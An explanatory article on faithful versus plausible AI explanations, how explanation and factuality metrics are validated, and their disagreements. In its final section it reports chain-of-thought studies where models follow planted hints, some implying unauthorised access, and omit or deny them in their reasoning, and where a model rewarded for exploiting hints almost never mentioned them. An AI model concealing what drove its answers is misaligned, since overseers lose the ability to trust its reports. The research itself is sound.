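# Perceived and measured faithfulness of AI explanations, and how explanation and factuality metrics are validated

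## What faithfulness and factuality mean

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of why the model produced it. Lenders send explanations to applicants they turn down, and developers use them to look for the cause of an error. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Factuality is a separate property that applies to any statement, and a statement is factual if it is true of the world. Researchers compute scores for both properties because models write far more text than people can check, and because nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network. Readers also form their own impressions, which can disagree with the scores, and either can be wrong.

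### Three forms of explanation

Most of the research concerns three forms of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates all three with one fact-checking example, in which a language model has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim. The claim links the Rodney King riots to the most populous county in the USA, and the evidence mentions Los Angeles County, California.

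A highlight explanation marks or scores the parts of the input that supposedly mattered. Here it might mark the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA", or it might pair whole phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County". A separate procedure usually computes the scores, for example by deleting one word at a time and measuring how much the model's output changes.

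A written explanation consists of ordinary sentences, which the model itself usually writes after its answer. For this item, it could read, "Supported, because the riots happened in Los Angeles County, and no US county has more residents." A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, such as "The riots happened in Los Angeles County. That county has the largest population in the country. So the evidence supports the claim."

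Those two texts are worded almost alike but appear in different positions. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes the model's output as y ⊕ ε when the explanation ε follows the answer y, and as ε ⊕ y for a chain of thought, where ⊕ joins two pieces of text. A language model generates each piece of text based on what comes before it, so an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced that answer, whereas a chain of thought may have. For this reason, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires the explanation to reflect the decision process, from "causal" faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning.

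### Faithful to the model, convincing to a reader

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of an explanation that can be plausible without being faithful comes from a system with an added component that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Training makes the component's text resemble what people write, but nothing ties that text to the system's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that setting, because an odd-looking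 one would put the judge on guard.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will differ from what the model did on some inputs. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful in only one region of the possible inputs. Most later metrics return a graded score, but every such score is a proxy that rests on assumptions because, as Sun puts it, the decision process is not directly observable.

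Perceived faithfulness is a person's judgement that an explanation shows how the model reached its output. It is close to plausibility, but a reader can find an argument convincing and still doubt that the model used it. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had participants rate explanations of hate-speech classifications on separate five-point scales for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. These ratings measure participants' impressions; Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge faithfulness itself. A further property, simulatability, is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do.

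### A loan refused because of a postcode

Suppose a lender's model rejects an application because of the applicant's postcode. Changing only the postcode would have led the model to approve the loan, while raising only the income would not. But the letter to the applicant gives "low income" as the reason.

This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Lenders do care about income and the applicant has no reason to doubt the letter, so perceived faithfulness may be high. But income did not affect the decision, so if the applicant takes a second job and reapplies, the model will reject the application again.

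The letter can be unfaithful without saying anything false about the applicant. Suppose the applicant's income is well below the average among approved borrowers. "Your income is low" is then factually true, but the explanation is still unfaithful because it wrongly gives low income as the reason for the model's decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

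Suppose the letter says "postcode" instead. That reason is faithful, but many applicants will find it implausible, since a street address has no obvious bearing on whether someone repays a debt. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the duty to notify applicants, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The creditor must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Part of the purpose is to deter discrimination, and an innocuous false reason would defeat that purpose. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat these rules as a legal demand for faithfulness. They note that the Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex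 algorithms in 2025 but that the underlying requirements still stand.

A faithful explanation can also accompany a bad decision, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the rejection was a mistake, but "postcode" is still the accurate explanation for it and the one that would help someone find the mistake.

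Even the faithful letter is ambiguous. Suppose the model rejects everyone from this postcode and also rejects everyone with debts above some limit, and the applicant falls under both rules. The letter is accurate if it means that the postcode was enough for a rejection, but false if it means that the applicant would have got the loan with another postcode, because the debts would still have led to a rejection. Shanklin and colleagues argue that highlight explanations are generally ambiguous in this way. Faithfulness requires an explanation to match the model's behaviour, but marking a word or naming a factor does not specify which claim about that behaviour is being made. They prove that each of three common faithfulness measures can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from another of the three. In their view, the right measure depends on what the explanation is used for.

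### True of the world, supported by a source

A statement is factually consistent if a given source text supports it, and factual if it is true. A statement can have either property without the other. If a typing error on the application form cut the applicant's income to a tenth, a letter quoting the wrong figure is consistent with the file but false. True statements without support are common in question answering. For example, a model asked who wrote *Hamlet* may answer "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon" when the dataset's reference answer is only "Shakespeare".

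*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) expresses the difference in formulas. R stands for the reference answers, c is any claim in the model's answer, and R ⊨ c means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for c.

- The answer fails on factual consistency if for some claim c, R ⊨ c does not hold.
- The answer fails on factuality if some claim c contradicts R, or is a specific checkable claim and is false.

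The Stratford answer fails the consistency criterion but passes the factuality criterion. A scorer that uses the consistency criterion to measure factuality will therefore penalise correct elaborations. The factuality formula is also a simplification, because it treats the reference as correct and counts any contradiction of it as an error.

Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean factual consistency. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "factuality hallucinations", which conflict with real-world knowledge, from "faithfulness hallucinations", which depart from the prompt or the supplied context. Its example of a faithfulness hallucination is a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reported an approval. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*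 (2025) defines faithfulness more loosely, as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which merges factuality and consistency. In research on explanations, faithfulness means how well an explanation fits the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both senses, then adopts fit to the model's reasoning.

The ambiguity is most harmful when the text being evaluated is itself an explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) scores models' explanations of their own answers with a metric that defines faithfulness as being reliable and "firmly rooted in the underlying context". One component of the metric has a model write five questions based on the explanation, then checks whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them. An explanation could fully pass this check even if the model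 reached its original answer in a way the explanation doesn't describe.

The text of an answer reveals little about whether its citations are faithful. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a system that answers from retrieved documents names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the system drew the answer from that document. The model may instead have produced the answer from its training and attached a matching document afterwards, and the output would be identical.

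### What it takes to trust a metric

A metric is a procedure that returns a score. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* writes a faithfulness metric as a function F(x, y, ε, M) of the input, the answer, the explanation and the model. The model is needed because a score computed from the three texts alone could not distinguish two models that give the same answer and explanation for different reasons. A factual consistency metric needs only a text and a source to check it against. Increasingly, metrics are LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to grade another model's output.

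A test suite is a collection of cases with an expected result for each. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) describes CheckList, a method for testing language models that includes simple examples with known answers, invariance tests, where a change to the input should not change the result, and directional tests, where it should change the result in a known way. A reference label is a verdict, usually human, that researchers check a metric against. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, one annotator labelled 900 question–answer pairs as hallucinated or not, and a second independently labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce, and is calculated as (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). For example, two people who each call half the answers false and agree on 90% of them score (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

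Metrics themselves need testing because they contradict each other. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) scored several highlight methods on an image classifier with different faithfulness metrics, and the same method ranked best or worst depending on the metric. They call this testing meta-evaluation, "the process of evaluating the evaluation method". A plainer word is validation, which means testing whether a score measures what it is supposed to. Researchers commonly use four kinds of test.

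One way to validate a metric is to compare its scores with reference labels or expert ratings, often by correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Noise in either set limits the correlation. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, give the ceiling as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If the metric has a reliability of 0.9 and the human ratings 0.4, the correlation cannot exceed 0.6, even if the metric measures exactly the right thing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, add that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels, and they call checking against labelled data alone a "very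 narrow definition of validity". The problem is worse for faithfulness, because the labels would have to come from someone who already knew why the model did what it did.

One way to validate a metric is to check whether it agrees with other metrics of the same thing. This needs no labels, but agreement is weak evidence unless someone has already validated the other metrics, because two bad metrics can share a flaw. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the metrics may be testing different claims, as with the two readings of "postcode". Wallach and colleagues pair this test with a check that the metric does not track measures of something else, which a faithfulness score would fail if it mostly rose with the fluency of the prose.

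One way to validate a metric is to test whether it correctly ranks cases known to differ. Diagnosticity is the probability that a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a false statement, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures, and perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1. Both measures require knowing in advance which explanation is more faithful or which cases are positive. Researchers can build artificial tasks in which they decide which features matter, but Hedström and colleagues caution that even there the trained model may not decide in the way its builders intended.

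A metric should give nearly the same score when it grades the same output twice, which an LLM judge may not do, or when a change to the input is too small to alter the model's prediction. Hedström and colleagues rely on tests of this type because they don't require knowing the true explanation. A metric that gave every explanation the same score would pass, so they also require the score to change when they severely disrupt the input or the model. Passing both tests shows that a metric is reliable, but not that it measures faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues hold that nobody can establish that without true explanations to compare against.

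## Measuring the faithfulness of highlighted inputs

Most faithfulness metrics for highlights assume that if the highlighted words mattered to the model, changing them should affect its output more than changing the other words. To test this, researchers alter the input, run the model again and measure the change in its score, usually the probability it assigns to its original answer. They don't need to know the true explanation in advance, but the result depends on which alterations they make and which changes in the score they treat as evidence of faithfulness.

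### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Two widely used metrics come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let x be the input, R the highlighted words, and s the probability of the answer that the model gives for the full input. Then:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R), where x∖R is the input without the highlighted words
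- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R), where s(R) is the score when the model sees only the highlighted words

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should lower the score. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because a value near zero means the highlighted words alone produce almost the full score. Some papers use different conventions. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, subtract the drop in score from 1, so high sufficiency is good. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats low comprehensiveness as the faithful result.

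Most highlight methods score every word, so evaluators have to decide how many of the top-scoring words count as the highlight. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number of words that human annotators marked in the dataset, or average the metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They call the averaged metric the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

Infidelity uses the importance numbers themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as:

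infidelity = E[(I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of importance scores, one per input feature, and I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. I·φ is the sum of each feature's change times its importance, which is the drop in score that the explanation predicts. The actual drop is s(x) − s(x − I). E averages the squared error over the possible changes, so zero is a perfect result.

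In the example of the lender's model that rejected an applicant because of a postcode, the applicant's postcode and income can each be coded as 1, and a favourable value of either as 0. Suppose the rejection score is 0.9 with the applicant's postcode and 0.2 with a favourable one, whatever the income. An explanation that gives 0.7 to postcode and 0 to income has an infidelity of zero. The misleading letter corresponds to 0 for postcode and 0.7 for income. If the perturbation I changes one feature at a time, this false explanation is wrong by 0.7 in both cases, so its infidelity is 0.49. But if I always changes both features together, the explanation correctly predicts that the score will drop by 0.7, so its infidelity is zero.

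Yeh and colleagues prove the general version. When I is a single fixed change from the input to some baseline, an explanation is optimal if its predicted contributions add up to the total drop in the score, however it divides that total among the features. When I consists of tiny changes to one feature at a time, the optimal explanation is the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each feature. Under a particular weighting over sets of features, the optimal explanation is the Shapley values, which divide the total by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the adding-up test as a separate faithfulness metric and notes that methods designed to add up pass it trivially.

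### Redundant cues and opposite rankings

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that this film review is positive: "The film is never slow and not too long." Highlight A marks "never" and "not", while highlight B marks "never slow".

| | Score after removing it | Comprehensiveness | Score when keeping only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Highlight B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

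A scores higher on comprehensiveness and B on sufficiency. The review contains two cues, "never slow" and "not too long", and either is enough for a positive verdict. B contains one whole cue, so it supports the verdict by itself, but removing it leaves the other cue in place. A contains one word from each cue, "never" and "not". Removing them turns the review into "The film is slow and too long", but on their own they give the model almost no information.

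Both results are valid, but they answer different questions. B identifies words that would have been enough for the verdict, while A identifies words the verdict could not do without. The answers tend to match when there is only one cue, but ordinary text often repeats cues, so they can differ.

Such reversals also occur in real data, though often by small margins. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared highlights from gradients with highlights from attention weights, the numbers that control how much a model draws on each word. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) and attention did better on sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112). LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's responses to many altered inputs, beat both on both metrics. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that metrics also disagree on tables of data. For images,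 *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics that alter pixels step by step tend to produce similar rankings to metrics that correlate importance with the model's scores. Using only a few metrics of similar design may therefore overstate how much metrics agree.

Many researchers report several metrics together. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports infidelity, deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency for six models. Readers can then see where the metrics disagree, but not which one to follow.

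### An incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. Their proof that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity are all non-equivalent uses a model with four features and three explanations, here called K, L and M. The model scores 20 with all four features present, and removing one lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

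| Explanation | Importance of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| L | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| M | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one metric. K exactly matches the drop in score from removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two highest-ranked features. K's top two produce a score of 1 without the others, which gives K the worst sufficiency, 20 − 1 = 19. M ranks the other two features highest, and removing them leaves only K's top two, so M has the best comprehensiveness. The model behaves reasonably, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

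According to Shanklin and colleagues, every such metric involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. They rewrite eight published metrics in these terms and show that each ranks explanations exactly as it did before.

| Metric | Comparison | Favourable response | Combination |
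|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The drop matches the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, replaced | Larger drops for sets with higher total importance | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Highlight removed | Score falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top-ranked features disturbed | Score falls early | Mean |
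| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features disturbed | Score moves up or down | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the highlight kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Features restored in order of rank | Score recovers early | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Lower-ranked features disturbed | Score stays still | Mean |

Small differences between rows can reverse the result. If removing a word raises the model's score, that counts against the word under comprehensiveness. The prediction gap on important features ignores the direction of the change, so a similar rise counts in the word's favour.

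Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics disagree because they define different quantities, since the requirement they share is incomplete. A highlight, like the word "postcode" in the lender's letter, can stand for more than one claim about the model, and different metrics test different claims. If the metrics instead measured one quantity with different amounts of error, researchers could look for the most accurate one.

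The argument is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, where the two claims are easy to state, but it is less general than it may look. The framework includes only metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on original and altered inputs, which excludes metrics that retrain the model. The shared idea of accuracy results partly from this selection. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to such metrics. They also accept that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could be part of a metric's meaning in one setting and a source of error in another.

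### Choosing the reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues use the US rules on letters refusing credit to test how far the setting where an explanation is used can narrow the choice of metric. They examine a procedure developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups the model's inputs into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved borrower. Starting from the approved profile, it switches the factors one by one to the applicant's values, measures how much each switch changes the score, and averages each factor's effect over all possible orders. The letter names the factors with the largest average effects.

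In this setting, there are good reasons to choose an approved profile close to the borderline. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of granting it. The official interpretation of the rules lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. Applicants also need to learn where they fell short, and comparing them with an outstanding borrower would show a much larger gap than the one they had to close. The bank's procedure allows a borderline profile, although its published illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each input.

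The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score only when both are present, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 independently. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a letter that gives two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

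Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite flaw. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. The rules do not settle which method to use, because a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender who uses the bank's procedure still has to justify splitting joint effects.

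### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing "never slow" from the film review leaves "The film is and not too long". Models learn mostly from ordinary written text, so a change in their output may come mostly from the broken grammar rather than the loss of those two words. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the better form of this objection is about training. A model has no training data for inputs with words removed, so its response to them depends heavily on design settings and on the random initial values of its weights, while people expect a highlight to show what the model learned from data. A common form of the objection is that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information disappeared or because the input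 looked strange. Hase and colleagues consider this too weak, because for one trained model only the words changed, so removing them did cause the drop.

The clearest example is a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which the training data did not determine.

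Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words, using ten copies each of two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random words each way and measured accuracy, assuming that stranger inputs cause more errors. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with a placeholder or blocked the model's attention to them. Setting the words' internal vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the placeholder. Two laboratories could therefore get different faithfulness scores for the same highlights if they remove words differently.

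Their remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs as well. For every training example, they added a copy with the same correct answer but most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on normal inputs by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on damaged ones by up to 22.9 points. The best comprehensiveness score that a random search could find also fell by up to 24 points. Some of the high scores on ordinary models were therefore artefacts, because it is easier to find words whose removal destroys a model's confidence when the model has never been trained on damaged inputs.

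*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this remedy in its definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict the effects of alterations, and the alterations must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training or that the training explicitly allowed for. Developers can meet this condition for their own models, but an auditor usually cannot, and retraining a deployed model would produce a different model from the one under audit.

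Other researchers keep the model unchanged and alter the input less drastically. Zhao and Aletras use soft erasure, which sets random parts of each word's vector to zero. A word with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its vector in the sufficiency test and loses about 80% in the comprehensiveness test. Every word's importance affects the result, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off. Soft erasure improved the diagnosticity of both metrics, but for comprehensiveness it rose only from 0.394 to 0.529, which is little better than guessing.

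*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identified a problem with soft erasure. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the input than one that gives low scores, so it may do better on sufficiency regardless of how well it ranks the words. The paper corrects for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. After this correction, no highlight method was consistently best on sufficiency in tests on Llama and Mistral models.

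Large language models raise problems that gentler erasure does not solve. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the input. Models can keep predicting a review's sentiment after every sentiment word is removed. They may also refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural, or change their answer because a comma is missing. A stable score after a highlight is removed can therefore mean that the highlight was wrong, that other words carried the same information, or that the model could answer without the text.

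### Comparison with random highlights

Deleting almost any words can lower a model's score, so the size of the drop means little without a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues reported results for random highlights. On one fact-checking dataset, highlights based on attention weights scored almost the same as random ones, with 0.037 against 0.034 on comprehensiveness and 0.122 for both on sufficiency.

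In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) base their metric on this comparison. They keep the highlighted words, alter the rest, and measure how much of the model's original score remains. They then repeat this with 50 random highlights of the same size. The win rate is the share of random highlights that the real one beats, so a rate of about 50% means the explanation is no better than chance. The test is a form of sufficiency because it leaves only the highlight intact, and a highlight like A in the film review would do badly on it.

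One method, deletion, removes the words outside the highlight. The other, retrieval infill, keeps the text at its original length by replacing those words with words from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out any that would give away the answer. In one example, a model rates "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive, and the highlight is "gorgeous" and "seductive". The highlight's win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill.

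The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets, and highlights from both attention and gradients, for a total of 56 configurations. With deletion, 18 of the 56 had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients, which often gave the most importance to function words at the start of a sentence. Most of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%, and because ties count as losses, highlights no better than chance can score slightly below 50%. It is therefore safer to conclude that many of these highlights showed no advantage over random words than that a third of the configurations produced misleading highlights.

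Changing how the input was altered could reverse the result. For the Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention highlights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For the Qwen model on the same dataset, both rates were about 77%. Switching methods moved five of the 28 attention configurations across the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. Deletion gave the higher win rate for most short texts, while infill did so for most models on long film reviews, so neither is consistently the stricter test. Rephrasing the question also raised the gradient win rate on e-SNLI from 14.7% to 68.6% for GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

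Comparing with random highlights controls for the damage that any alteration of that size would do, but not for damage that depends on which words remain. The gap between deletion and infill suggests that this second kind of damage can be large. Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend reporting the figures for both deletion and infill and treating the gap as uncertainty about the explanation. But even if the two figures agree, that doesn't show that the highlight would pass a test of comprehensiveness.

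They also checked whether highlights with high win rates resemble the words that people mark as evidence. On e-SNLI, with about 400 examples for each of three models, the correlation between win rate and overlap with human highlights was below 0.04 in absolute value. Samples of this size would usually detect a correlation of about 0.14, but they could miss a weaker one, and noise in the win rates could also hide a relationship. For highlights that pair phrases from different parts of the input, Sun found a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations. A benchmark that scores highlights by their overlap with human ones therefore gives little indication of whether they are faithful. Human highlights are only a proxy for how convincing an explanation seems, and readers' ratings are a separate kind of evidence.

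## Measuring the faithfulness of written explanations and reasoning

Researchers test a highlight by removing the highlighted words, but a written explanation doesn't identify which words to remove. They first have to decide what a sentence such as "I weighed the candidates' skills" claims about the model. Then they change the question, the chain of thought or the model itself, and check whether the effect on the answer matches what the explanation implies.

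| Test | What researchers change | What they observe | What counts against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | They add a cue that points to one answer | Whether the answer switches, and whether the text acknowledges the cue | The answer switches and the text omits the cue |
| Damaged chain of thought | They shorten it, insert a mistake, reword it or replace it with filler | The final answer | A cut or mistake leaves the answer unchanged, or the benefit comes from length or phrasing |
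| Input contributions | They hide parts of the input | Which parts affect the answer and which affect the explanation | Different parts matter for the two |
| Concept-level counterfactual | They change one fact in the question | How far the answers shift, and how often explanations cite that fact | Explanations cite facts with little effect and omit facts with a large one |
| Unlearning | They alter the model's weights to remove one reasoning step | The answer | No removal changes the answer, though this is not conclusive |

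### Planted hints

In the best-known test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. A cue might say that an expert favours option A. The researcher asks each question with and without the cue, and keeps the cases where the model switches to the cued option. The cue probably influenced those answers, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turpin and colleagues found models often gave other reasons instead.

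In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied the test to two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or invented metadata that contained an answer. In others, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and could see the answer there. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

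The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that it would rely more on its chain of thought and therefore acknowledge hints more often. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

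Anthropic notes that its questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. On harder problems, a model might have to write down the reasoning it actually uses. The test also covers only the influence the researcher planted. A model could acknowledge the professor's opinion every time and never mention that an applicant's gender affects its hiring advice.

The test has since become much less useful for the most capable models, because they seldom follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably and that Anthropic "retired" the test, in their word, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They quote that model's system card, the developer's report on its testing, as stating that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores the hints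 is harder to mislead, but its explanations may still omit whatever does influence its answers. Mayne and colleagues now score explanations by how well they help an observer predict the model's behaviour.

Many models with publicly available weights still follow planted hints. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested 12 of them on 498 questions with five kinds of hint, for a total of 29,880 hinted runs. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of these, about a third. The test therefore still produces plenty of cases, but someone has to decide in which of them the model acknowledged the hint.

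### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces. The first looks for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second adds a panel of three language models, which vote on the traces where no pattern matched. The third is an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decides whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer. The patterns alone gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the patterns plus the panel 82.6%, and the Claude judge 69.7%.

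The gap between the panel and the Claude judge varied greatly with the kind of hint:

| Kind of hint | Traces | Patterns plus panel | Claude judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone suggests an answer) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave this answer before) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata (the answer appears in attached data) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
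| Unethical (the answer comes from improper access) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader (the answer appears in grading code) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

For sycophancy hints, the panel's method accepted 883 traces that the Claude judge rejected, and rejected only two that the judge accepted. Young describes a typical trace of the first kind, in which the model notes that a professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The patterns match the mention of the professor, but the Claude judge rejects the trace because it presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

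Young considers both readings defensible, and calls them "mention" and "dependence". They are different properties, because a trace can mention a hint and deny that it mattered. In all of these cases, the model had given a different answer without the hint. If faithfulness means describing what produced the output, a trace that describes the answer's agreement with the professor as a coincidence is misleading. A mention may still be enough for a supervisor who only needs to know that the model had seen an improper hint.

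Some of the disagreement may be ordinary error. In 297 metadata cases, the Claude judge accepted traces that the panel's method had rejected, so the judge was not simply stricter. In one example, the model wrote that an answer seemed most consistent with "the expected format", and the judge took this as a reference to the metadata. No person labelled the traces, so the study cannot show how often either method was wrong. Young's figures for the patterns alone also conflict, because the reported figure is 74.4% but the breakdown by hint type averages about 82%.

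Which models ranked highest also depended on the classifier. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with the Claude judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B came ninth with the panel and third with the judge. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The overall rates from the patterns and the Claude judge differed by less than five points, but the patterns gave a rate 29 points higher than the judge's for Qwen3.5-27B and 23 points lower for Nemotron-Nano-9B.

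DeepSeek R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with the Claude judge, while Anthropic reported 39%. The two studies used different prompts, model versions and classifiers, so the higher scores are not evidence that the model improved. Young recommends that researchers publish the judge's full prompt and report the range of scores from at least two classifiers.

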